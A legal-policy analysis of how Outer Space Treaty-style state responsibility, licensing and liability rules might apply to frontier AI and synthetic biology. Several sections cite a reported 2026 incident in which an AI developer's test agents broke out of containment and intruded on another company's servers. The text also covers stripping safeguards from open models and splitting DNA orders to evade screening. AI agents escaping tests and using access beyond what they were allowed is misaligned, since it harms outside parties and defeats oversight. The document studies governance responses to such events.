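Governments without frontier developers of their own are in a weak position. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments*, written from the perspective of Asian public bodies, warns that after such a breach there may be "nobody we can readily compel".

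### Full attribution

With this clause in force, Canada would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke into the servers, which OpenAI has admitted, and that the test was an American activity, which nobody would dispute. Canada could demand an end to unsafe tests, assurances against repetition, and compensation. It could complain even if the agents had only looked at files and damaged nothing.

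Under full attribution, the United States could not defend itself by showing that OpenAI had taken precautions or that the agents had exceeded their instructions. Chesterman notes that a state is already responsible for AI systems used by its own agencies, even when the systems exceed their intended limits. Full attribution would extend that rule to OpenAI's systems.

The best reason for the clause is that the company holds the evidence of its own carelessness. METR's account of the July incident relies on three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the review and limited it to the events of one week. A foreign government has no right to even that much access, and would not need it under full attribution.

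However, the clause would turn a company's accident into a wrong by one state against another. The injured state could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to press the offending state to comply. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and shut down hospitals and power stations across China, full attribution would legally make this an attack by the United States, and China might claim a right to use force in self-defence. The treaty should therefore make attribution under the clause a ground for reparation but not for force.

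American officials might like the clause because, after a cyberattack by a nominally private Chinese firm, the United States would no longer have to prove that the firm was working for the Chinese government. China would gain the same advantage in disputes involving OpenAI, and could deal with the US government rather than the company, as the Soviet Union had wanted for space activities. Chinese developers release many of their best models for download, so China would presumably insist that a state is not responsible for what other people do with the copies.

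Neither government is likely to agree while its own companies' systems remain hard to control. The July incident would have made the United States the first country in breach, which gives it a reason to refuse.

### Authorization with due diligence

Canada's prospects under this clause would depend on what American regulators had done before July. If the United States had joined the treaty and let OpenAI run the test without permission, it would be in breach straight away. To recover the cost of the servers, Canada would also have to show that proper supervision would probably have prevented the damage.

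If OpenAI had a licence, the argument would depend on how carefully officials had examined the test. They should have asked how the company would keep the agents isolated once the filters were off, who would watch them, and how quickly someone could shut them down. The agents coordinated for days, which is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was poor. It is weaker evidence against the government, which may have approved a sensible monitoring plan that the company did not follow.

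The word "test" in the clause matters because the agents ran on one model that OpenAI had not released. A law that required permission only for releases would have missed part of what went wrong. Two of the measures Belfield suggests, a risk assessment before training and independent testing during it, would have come closer to covering the problem, but they would need to address the safety of the tests as well as the model.

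A government might also supervise developers through the companies that supply their computing power. *From Compute to Coercion*, a summary of a conference paper, suggests that states could exercise due diligence by requiring cloud providers to identify customers, keep records and report dangerous activity. These rules would help against an anonymous attacker. They would have helped less in July, when the customer was a well-known company doing authorized research, although good records would have made the later investigation easier.

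The main attraction of the clause is that it requires governments to do only what they can. No regulator can guarantee that a model is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI safety institute's warning that its tests cannot certify safety. If a state had required strong safeguards and checked them, the failure of one safeguard would not by itself put the state in breach.

That is also the clause's main weakness, because Canada would then have to bear the loss or leave Hugging Face to recover it from OpenAI. The duty to hand over evidence is meant to solve the further problem of proof, but a careless government would have strong reason to withhold the most damaging documents. Independent investigators with a right of access would be more reliable than the accused government's account.

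The United States and China could accept the duty to license more easily than the other two clauses, because it leaves licensing to national officials and does not require foreign inspectors in American or Chinese laboratories. Trager and colleagues chose national regulators for their scheme partly to protect companies' secrets. China already regulates generative AI, so the duty to license would be a smaller change for it than the duty to share evidence.

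The United States would find the licensing duty harder to meet than it did in the 1960s, because Congress would have to create a licence for an industry that has grown up without one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic governance so that it is better placed to cooperate abroad when an opportunity arises. On that view, an American licensing law would come first and the treaty would extend it to other countries. The paper also argues for private oversight bodies over government ones, which the clause could allow as long as the government remained answerable for their work.

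Belfield's plan rewards good regulation with access to advanced chips. The United States could therefore offer to relax its chip export controls if China accepted the clause and let others verify its compliance. The same reward would not persuade the United States, because its own companies design the chips.

### State liability for damage

Of the five plans, only Chesterman's cites space law here, calling the Liability Convention "an interesting model". Under a similar clause for AI, Canada would have to show that OpenAI's agents had damaged the servers. The United States would then owe the cost of rebuilding them, no matter how careful it or OpenAI had been.

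The drafters would need to define damage more fully than the Liability Convention does. After Cosmos 954, Canada had to argue that clean-up costs counted as damage, and much of the cost of a break-in likewise comes from investigation and repair. If the agents had copied private files without altering anything, Canada might have no claim unless the clause treated a loss of confidentiality as damage. HSF Kramer reported that Hugging Face was still working out whether the agents had affected partners' or customers' data, so the time limit for claims should run from the discovery of the damage.

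*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares ways of paying for large accidents in other fields, including nuclear power and vaccines. Private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and the loss is easy to measure, so the clause would work best for the least serious accidents. The Canadian servers would meet both conditions, but a financial crisis set off by an AI system would not, because the losses would spread through many countries and every government would dispute their cause.

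Tran also asks why taxpayers should insure a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. One answer is to make the developer repay the state. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), from an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes a domestic law that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm. Developers could not escape liability by arguing that a model "acted on its own". But damage to one company's servers would probably not count as catastrophic, so the United States would need a broader law to recover from OpenAI any compensation it paid Canada.

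This clause is the simplest for an injured country to use. It also covers accidents caused by a company whose government took due care, which a due diligence standard does not. However, it only requires compensation for harm and doesn't forbid anything. A government might prefer to pay for occasional damage and leave a profitable industry alone, and no government could pay for the worst outcomes that MIRI and others fear.

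The United States and China would pay most of the compensation, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. They could still agree to this, as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted unlimited liability under the Liability Convention even though they were the states most likely to have to pay. But those two states could expect falling debris to cause little damage, whereas nobody can predict how much damage AI will cause. The United States and China would probably want a limit on payments, compulsory insurance for developers and a common fund for losses above that limit. The United States already limits payments and requires insurance for rocket launches, so it might accept both for AI if China took on the same liability for its own companies.

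## A responsibility clause for private biotechnology

Governments already owe one another several duties over private biological work, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would have few existing rules to build on. The Biological Weapons Convention requires governments to stop people from making biological weapons, and two protocols cover trade in genetically modified organisms and the damage those organisms cause. How much an Article VI clause would add depends on the gaps in these three agreements.

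### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons. *Biological Weapons*, published by the United Nations disarmament centre UNRCPD, gives the number of parties as 189, far more than the Outer Space Treaty has.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines the weapons partly by purpose. It covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". A vaccine company may therefore grow a virus that would count as a weapon without a peaceful justification, and the article applies to viruses built from synthetic DNA as well as natural ones.

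Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is the important provision for private activity. It requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, says in *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* that the right measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system. Governments typically control who may hold dangerous pathogens and who may export them.

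Article IV is clearer than the similar wording in MIRI's draft treaty on AI because it requires states to take measures. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) calls this an "obligation of conduct", which a state can meet even if someone makes a weapon anyway. In 2007, the International Court of Justice took a similar view of the duty to prevent genocide.

In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo grew anthrax bacteria and sprayed them from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, apparently because the cult had used a vaccine strain. Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, another state could have complained only by showing that Japan had failed to take necessary measures. If the convention had also contained a clause like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, then on Cheng's reading the cult's work would have counted as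 Japan's own, and Japan would have broken the ban in Article I of the convention however good its laws and police were.

Article IV does not mention licences, but Berman argues that it requires governments to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, because "necessary" measures have to keep up with the technology. Berman makes the same argument about Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to control the production, use, storage and transfer of biological materials that could be used in weapons.

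The argument is sensible as policy but weaker as law. Berman acknowledges that most countries have no rules on DNA synthesis. Either nearly all the convention's parties are in breach, or they do not understand Article IV to require screening, and their practice is evidence of what it means. Berman proposes that the parties declare at a review conference that the convention requires them to regulate synthesis. They have used such conferences to widen Article IV before. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, notes that one conference asked governments to prevent private actors from breaching any of the convention's provisions, including the ban on transferring weapons.

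### Modified organisms that cross borders

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds or fish. As the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, and its Nagoya—Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* explains, organisms meant for release into the environment need "advance informed agreement". The importing country receives a notification, assesses the risk and decides whether to accept the first shipment. Organisms in transit or bound for contained use, such as laboratory work, are exempt from this requirement, and the protocol does not apply to human medicines covered by other international agreements.

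The importing country gives its consent to a shipment. Creating an organism at home requires no foreign consent, even if the organism could spread abroad. If an organism escapes and may cross a border, the state where it escaped must notify and consult the countries it could affect.

Some developing countries wanted rules on compensation in the original protocol. Richer countries thought the subject too complex to settle in time, so the parties agreed to negotiate later. Those negotiations produced the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010, which took effect in March 2018. It had 41 parties when the Biosafety Clearing-House, the protocol's information service, published its factsheet. The United States has joined neither protocol.

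Suppose a fish farm imports modified salmon, and they escape into a river and displace a native species. Under the supplement, the "operator" must inform the authorities, evaluate the damage and take steps to limit or repair it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *About the Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* defines an operator as anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, so here it would probably be the farm. If the farm does nothing, the authorities can restore the river themselves and recover the cost from the farm. They can also act before any damage occurs, if it is likely enough. The country that exported the salmon owes nothing under the supplement, which does not change the ordinary law of state responsibility.

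| Rule | Authorization | Supervision | Does private conduct count as the state's? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Required for private activities | Required for as long as the activity lasts | Yes, on the usual reading | Reparation for a breach; Article VII deals with damage |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Only if it is a "necessary" measure | Only if it is a "necessary" measure | No; the state answers for its own failure to act | No specific rule |
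| Cartagena Protocol | The importing state's consent to the first shipment for release | States must manage the risks they identify | No | Left to the supplement |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur supplement | None | Authorities step in after damage, or when it is likely | No; the ordinary rules apply | The operator bears the cost of the response; other compensation depends on domestic law |

None of the three agreements gives other countries a clear right to insist that a government license and supervise private laboratories, and none makes a government responsible for what a laboratory does if that government has been careful.

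### Ordering DNA by post

Researchers can order a gene by sending its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA without needing a sample of the organism and mails it to them. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

Screening of DNA orders has been mostly voluntary, and it has failed in public tests. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. In 2024 researchers at MIT showed that they could easily order fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Turning fragments into a working virus takes laboratory skill, but Berman argues that AI tools and falling prices have made misuse easier.

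The United States has moved closest to a system of authorization. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a policy that will be in full force by October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

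But the policy depends on federal funding, so a company that takes no federal money may still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. Under an Article VI clause, the United States would then have failed to authorize a private activity, much as it arguably has with novel space missions that no agency licenses. Two bills in Congress could close the gap. One, S. 3741, would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American think tank AEI.

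Other governments have done less. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that Britain has only voluntary guidance, that a New Zealand bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on modified organisms, and that China and India have no national policy. Some large Chinese suppliers screen anyway, as members of an industry consortium. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require anyone selling dangerous sequences in the European Union to check the customer and the intended use, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

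#### Licensing and inspection

Governments could license suppliers, customers or both. Licensing suppliers is simpler, because there are fewer of them and they see every order. Berman mentions a proposal for FBI background checks on buyers as well, but thinks that selling only to licensed customers would severely restrict the market. As a compromise, governments could require customers to have a licence only when they order the most dangerous sequences. Many countries already let only approved laboratories receive the pathogens themselves.

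Inspection is also feasible. An official can place a disguised order for a dangerous sequence and see whether the supplier refuses it, and NIST will test suppliers this way. Governments could even test foreign suppliers without entering their premises, if the laws of both countries allowed it.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are harder to inspect. NSTM-6 requires such a machine to refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. But the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that this rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not require it. In the same article, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none recognizes it. A national regulator could detect this only if suppliers shared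 their records, and it could not see orders placed abroad.

#### Tracing an outbreak

Biosecurity experts use "attribution" to mean finding out who caused an outbreak. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat it as a way to deter attackers. An injured country would need to know who caused an outbreak before it could use attribution in the legal sense.

Suppose a supplier in state A sells DNA to a customer in state B, who takes it to state C and builds a virus that causes an outbreak in state D. To claim against A, D would have to show where the DNA came from and trace it through everyone who handled it, which Berman considers often infeasible. Even with full records, A could reply that its supplier sold only a harmless fragment and that a criminal in another country built the virus. Full attribution would help D much less against A than against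 C, where the weapon was made, because selling a fragment is not in itself a breach of the convention.

Authorization would be easier to enforce, because D would not have to wait for an outbreak. If A had promised to license its suppliers but had no licensing law, D could prove the breach from A's statutes alone. For DNA synthesis, authorization with due diligence, the second of the three clauses suggested for frontier AI, would therefore be more useful than full attribution.

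A screening rule for the American market could also reach foreign suppliers, probably faster than a treaty. Buyers in the United States account for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such a rule could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers. But it would miss the suppliers an attacker is most likely to choose.

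### Mirror-image organisms

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed sugars and their proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, which might become longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. Some biologists once hoped to make whole mirror organisms too. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026), George Church and Ed Regis proposed mirror life in *Regenesis* as a safe system that would not interact with the rest of nature.

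In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that this separateness would make mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognize the bacteria, which would have no natural predators, so they could infect people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. The group thought mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026), a report from a Japanese symposium on regulating the research, the group argued that nobody should create them unless new evidence dispelled these concerns.

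Later assessments have mostly agreed. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026). *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. None of these statements is legally binding on private laboratories.

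The existing treaties hardly cover the danger either. Someone who built a mirror bacterium out of curiosity would have a peaceful purpose, so the ban on biological weapons would probably not apply. If the bacterium stayed in the laboratory, no shipment would need consent under the Cartagena Protocol. Domestic rules can have a similar gap. Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that oversight based on lists of organisms and sequences works badly for engineered systems that fit no existing category. The United States began to move away from such lists in July 2026. Its new policy focuses on the potential consequences of an experiment (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), an approach that can cover organisms nobody has made yet.

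An Article VI clause would add more for mirror life than for DNA synthesis, provided the treaty also banned creating mirror organisms that can reproduce. National research or biosafety agencies could license the steps towards making one, but it is difficult to decide where licensing should start. Requiring a licence for every mirror molecule would burden drug research for little benefit, while a rule that applied only to finished organisms would come too late. Licensing might reasonably start with a mirror ribosome, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins, although some chemists want one for making drugs.

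Inspectors could check a laboratory's research plans, its purchases of mirror-image ingredients and the size of the systems it was assembling. They would find it harder to detect an escaped organism, because many standard tests use natural enzymes that do not work on mirror DNA. A meeting convened by Britain's Government Office for Science in January 2025 identified a need for new detection methods.

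Once found, a mirror organism might be easier to trace than an ordinary virus, because there would be no natural source to rule out and probably only a few laboratories could make it. Under full attribution, the injured states could hold the government of the laboratory that made it responsible. But if the warnings are right, the damage would far exceed what any government could pay, and the responsible state would be suffering it too. Supervising laboratories beforehand would therefore be much more useful than holding a government responsible afterwards.

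### Space law as a model for biology

The idea of using the Outer Space Treaty or planetary protection as a model for biotechnology is not well developed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that gene editing and synthetic biology will need new global as well as national governance. Berman wants binding rules on DNA synthesis and takes examples from international standards for food safety, aviation and banking.

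Planetary protection is the more natural comparison for mirror organisms. The 2024 warning puts the burden of proof on those who want to create them, as European reviewers did for samples from Mars. In both cases, a mistake could affect every country.

However, a Martian organism, if there is one, already exists, and scientists have to contain it to study it. A mirror bacterium will exist only if someone builds it, so governments can simply forbid building one. They could still let a scientific committee like COSPAR's panel write the technical standard. The line between a useful mirror molecule and a dangerous step towards an organism will move as the chemistry improves, and a committee can redraw it much faster than 189 governments can amend a treaty.

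## Where the comparison with space launches holds and where it fails

Rockets and satellites are unusually easy for governments to supervise. A launch is loud and bright, few countries have a launch site, and a satellite stays a single object that radar can track. AI models and engineered organisms share only some of these features, so a clause modeled on Article VI might achieve much less for them than Article VI does for space.

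### A visible event that can be licensed

Nobody can reach orbit unnoticed. The government that hosts a launch has an obvious point at which to refuse permission, and other governments can watch the launch with their own sensors.

The nearest counterpart to a space launch in frontier AI is a large training run. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Barnett works at MIRI, the non-profit whose draft treaty would ban the largest runs.

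A data centre of that size is hard to hide. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026 (*AI data centers*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using such images to check compliance with future AI agreements, because company publications are not sufficient.

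But a satellite image shows where the chips are but not what they are computing. A developer can use the same building to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows some methods from nuclear inspection, such as checking a building's design for hidden rooms. It also proposes cameras to ensure that nobody moves the chips or tampers with them. Inspectors using these methods would struggle to find a well-hidden data centre, or training that a developer has spread over many small ones.

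Governments could also require chips to report what they are doing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball objects that this would put a security weakness into every advanced AI chip. He cites a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks that exploited systems built for police wiretaps. Cameras and resident inspectors avoid that problem, but a state would have to admit its rivals' inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings, which space law has never required for a launch.

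A training run is also only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it would be better to ban dangerous AI directly, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. The proxy becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today, then in three years developers could reach it in the same time with about 3,700 chips at the lowest rate, or a single chip at the highest. Regulators could still inspect a building that housed 3,700 chips, but a single chip would not need such a building.

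Developers can also improve a model without another large training run. They can let it compute for longer before it answers, which *Beyond Training* (2026) treats as a separate way around limits on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that they can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original.

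Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model. A licence would then cover everything a frontier developer does, however much computing each project used, including internal tests like the one that led to the July 2026 break-in. This fits Article VI well, since the article covers activities and not only objects. The licence would not cover a small group that downloads and modifies a model, so governments would still need some control over what developers release.

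A space launch needs a launch pad, but someone can grow a dangerous microbe in an ordinary room. The best event to license is the purchase of synthetic DNA, but a lab with a benchtop machine can make the DNA itself. Licensing is more promising for mirror organisms, because anyone trying to build one would need years of specialized chemistry and unusual ingredients.

### Few actors and few sites

AI computing is about as concentrated as commercial spaceflight, in which American companies carried out about two-thirds of the launches in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make virtually all advanced chips, so counting new chips is easier than finding those already sold.

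Those who own AI computing power are not necessarily those who use it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers. A regulator that watched only those developers would therefore miss most of it, but would see most of it if it also watched the owners of data centres.

Suppose the world has 20 million advanced chips. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for two training runs of the largest size Barnett mentions. Barnett warns that legal sales and smuggling are both increasing the number of chips outside the big American data centres, and that governments may be unable to reverse this once it has gone far enough.

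Even so, this condition holds better for AI than the others do. Two countries lead the industry, as two led spaceflight in 1963, and Barnett thinks an agreement between the United States and China could plausibly bring in their allies.

Biotechnology is far more dispersed. Many universities, hospitals and companies have the skills and equipment to do risky work with microbes, and not all of them need to buy synthetic DNA.

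### A product that stays identifiable

Satellites change owners, and governments sometimes fail to register them, but each remains a single object. A regulator can tell an operator to move a satellite and then check that it has moved.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Barnett estimates that the leading downloadable models are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive, and a few GPUs can run a frontier model. Training leaves many copies on different machines. If a government ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, the developer could comply and still be unable to prove to another government that no copy survived.

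The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall these weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. A state can authorize such a release, but it cannot provide the continuing supervision of every copy that Article VI would require.

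Open models trailed the best closed ones in overall capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about three months in October 2025, so the gap is short but not clearly shrinking.

In hacking, the gap between open and closed models is a little wider but has narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. If these gaps persist, a licence for a closed frontier model would control its capabilities for less than a year before anyone could download a similar model.

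The downloaded model may also differ from the one officials examined. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the best of these methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Suppose an American company publishes a model, someone in Brazil removes its safeguards, and a criminal in Poland uses the result. The United States could have examined the release but has no authority over the later changes. An AI treaty would have to treat the release and the modification as separate activities, each with its own responsible state.

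*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models is misdirected, because researchers have also stripped safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through its fine-tuning service. That is a fair point, but a company that sells such a service can monitor its customers and cut them off. A stronger argument for openness is that it also helps defenders. Hugging Face used an open model to help protect itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

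The sensible way to adapt the space rules is to treat the release of an AI model like a launch and make the important decision beforehand. Governments have not yet done this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognize restrictions on release as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for imposing them. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly exclude open ones. A register would work better for closed models, because the developer decides which data centres may run them.

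An escaped microbe copies itself without anyone's help, so it is at least as hard to recall as a published AI model. It may be easier to identify, because laboratories can keep records of their samples and investigators can compare an escaped strain's DNA with those records.

### Damage traceable to one object

Canada had little trouble proving whose satellite had scattered radioactive debris over its territory. But Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers fault essentially impossible to prove when objects collide in orbit. Causation can therefore already be hard to prove under space law, and it would be harder to prove under a treaty on AI.

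Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company's legal responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Ball raises a similar problem with Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Someone harmed by Manus would find it easiest to sue Anthropic, even if Anthropic had contributed little to the harm.

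Good records would solve part of the problem. When a closed model running on its developer's servers does damage, investigators can reconstruct what happened, as METR partly did after the July break-in. They cannot do this if someone ran a downloaded model on private machines and kept no logs.

The law can also compensate victims without identifying a single culprit, as the Liability Convention does when two satellites collide and the wreckage falls on a third country. A similar rule could let the victim of an AI accident recover in full from any developer that helped to make the model. The victim would still have to show that an AI system caused the damage, and which one. Equivalent proof may be impossible in biology if nobody knows who ordered the DNA.

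### Damage that someone can pay for

The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million over the crash of its satellite Cosmos 954. AI and biotechnology could cause accidents of that size but also much larger ones, so Tran looks at compensation for serious harm in other fields.

Nuclear power offers the most developed example. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's operator was liable without proof of fault. The operator had to buy private insurance, initially worth about $50–65 million, and the federal government stood behind it. The Paris Convention, which several European countries use, now has three layers:

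- at least €700 million from the operator's insurance
- at least €500 million from public funds in the operator's country
- at least €300 million from the member states together

The operator must pay even after a natural disaster or a terrorist attack, and victims do not have to decide whom to sue. Claims for damaged property generally expire after ten years, while many countries allow thirty for personal injury because radiation can take decades to cause illness.

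Nuclear liability depends on a single operator who controls the plant and can afford insurance. Tran doubts that AI has an equivalent. A start-up that uses a model may be too small to pay, while the model's developer may have no control over how the start-up uses it. Countries would also disagree about how much to contribute. States with little nuclear power resisted paying for accidents at larger and riskier plants elsewhere, and states with few AI companies would object for the same reason.

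During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless. Victims could claim even in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could work the same way, which would help people who cannot realistically sue a foreign developer. Tran's objection to insuring a private technology with taxpayers' money would also apply to such a fund.

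Financial crises and environmental damage are less useful as models for compensation. In a financial crisis, governments and the International Monetary Fund act quickly to stabilize the system, without trying to repay each victim. That approach might suit an AI failure that disrupted several countries' banks or power grids. Environmental harm builds up slowly, and each government is tempted to leave the cost to others. Tran expects the same temptation with gradual harms from AI, such as public information becoming less reliable.

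Tran concludes that AI would probably need a mix of strict liability, shared funds and international insurance, but that rivalry between the United States and China is an obstacle.

#### Making the developer pay

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill for American states, puts the cost on companies. A frontier developer would be liable, whether or not it was careless, if its models caused any of the following:

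- 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths, injuries and property damage within a 12-month period could be counted together. Victims could claim the full amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, but businesses that only used it would be exempt. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

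The bill differs from the Liability Convention in who pays and who can claim. A victim would sue the company directly and would not need a government to take up the case. Foreign victims might be able to use the law too, because it applies whenever the model was available in the state that passed it. American law requires launch companies to buy insurance, but the bill does not require developers to do so, and a victim could collect no more than the developer could pay.

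Ball opposes holding developers liable for what customers do with their models, and compares developers with telephone companies, which do not compensate victims of phone fraud. The comparison is weak for the most capable models because, unlike a telephone, they can supply skills a criminal lacks. Ball's objection about cost is stronger, because only about half the money American defendants pay in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the country's vaccine injury programme.

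Ball agrees that a developer should face liability if its model escapes from a test and harms outsiders. A treaty on compensation could start with such cases, where the developer controlled the system and no customer's conduct complicates the claim.

#### Harm that nobody could repay

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, although spending up to 40 times as much would be worthwhile for the world.

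Making a state liable raises the limit on how much compensation can be paid but does not remove it. If the harm killed everyone, no one would be left to claim compensation or pay it.

A government that would suffer from a catastrophe alongside everyone else already has the strongest possible reason to prevent it, and a promise to pay compensation adds nothing. If it lets the risky work continue, its officials probably believe that the danger is small or that a rival will go ahead anyway, and the prospect of paying compensation changes neither belief.

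Liability for smaller accidents could still help prevent larger ones if both have the same causes. A company that has to pay whenever its agents escape from a test will build better barriers, and those may also hold back a more dangerous system. This works only if smaller accidents come first and companies learn from them. If a catastrophe would come without such a warning, governments have to rely on refusing permission in advance.

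### Supervisors who understand the activity

Engineers understand rockets well enough to estimate where debris will fall if one explodes. American officials can check a launch company's figures against data from decades of flights. These officials know less about what some payloads contain, as the tardigrades on Beresheet showed.

AI regulators start from a worse position. Barnett notes that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. An official who approves a training run therefore has to do so when even the applicant cannot predict the model's capabilities. Biosafety officials have long experience with known pathogens, but they too would have to judge a mirror bacterium without having seen one.

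Ball accepts that frontier AI needs some oversight but does not want a single government agency to provide it. Such an agency would depend on the companies for information and might come to share their views. Doctors, lawyers and other professions could also press it to hold back products that compete with them. Supervising AI will probably require using new technology, which governments are slow to adopt. The agency might also be underfunded. The American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had bipartisan support, but Ball found that it was underfunded and used outdated computers.

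Ball proposes that a government commission license several private oversight bodies. Each would set its own standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Those that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. If the commission found that an oversight body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and all the developers under it would lose their protection. This risk is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

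The plan still needs capable officials, because the commission would have to recognize negligent oversight. Ball concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes had recruited able staff, and their later work supports this. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release. UK AISI also ranked it first among the open models it had tested. Examining a published model is easier than supervising secret work inside a company, but both institutes evidently have the technical skill to begin.

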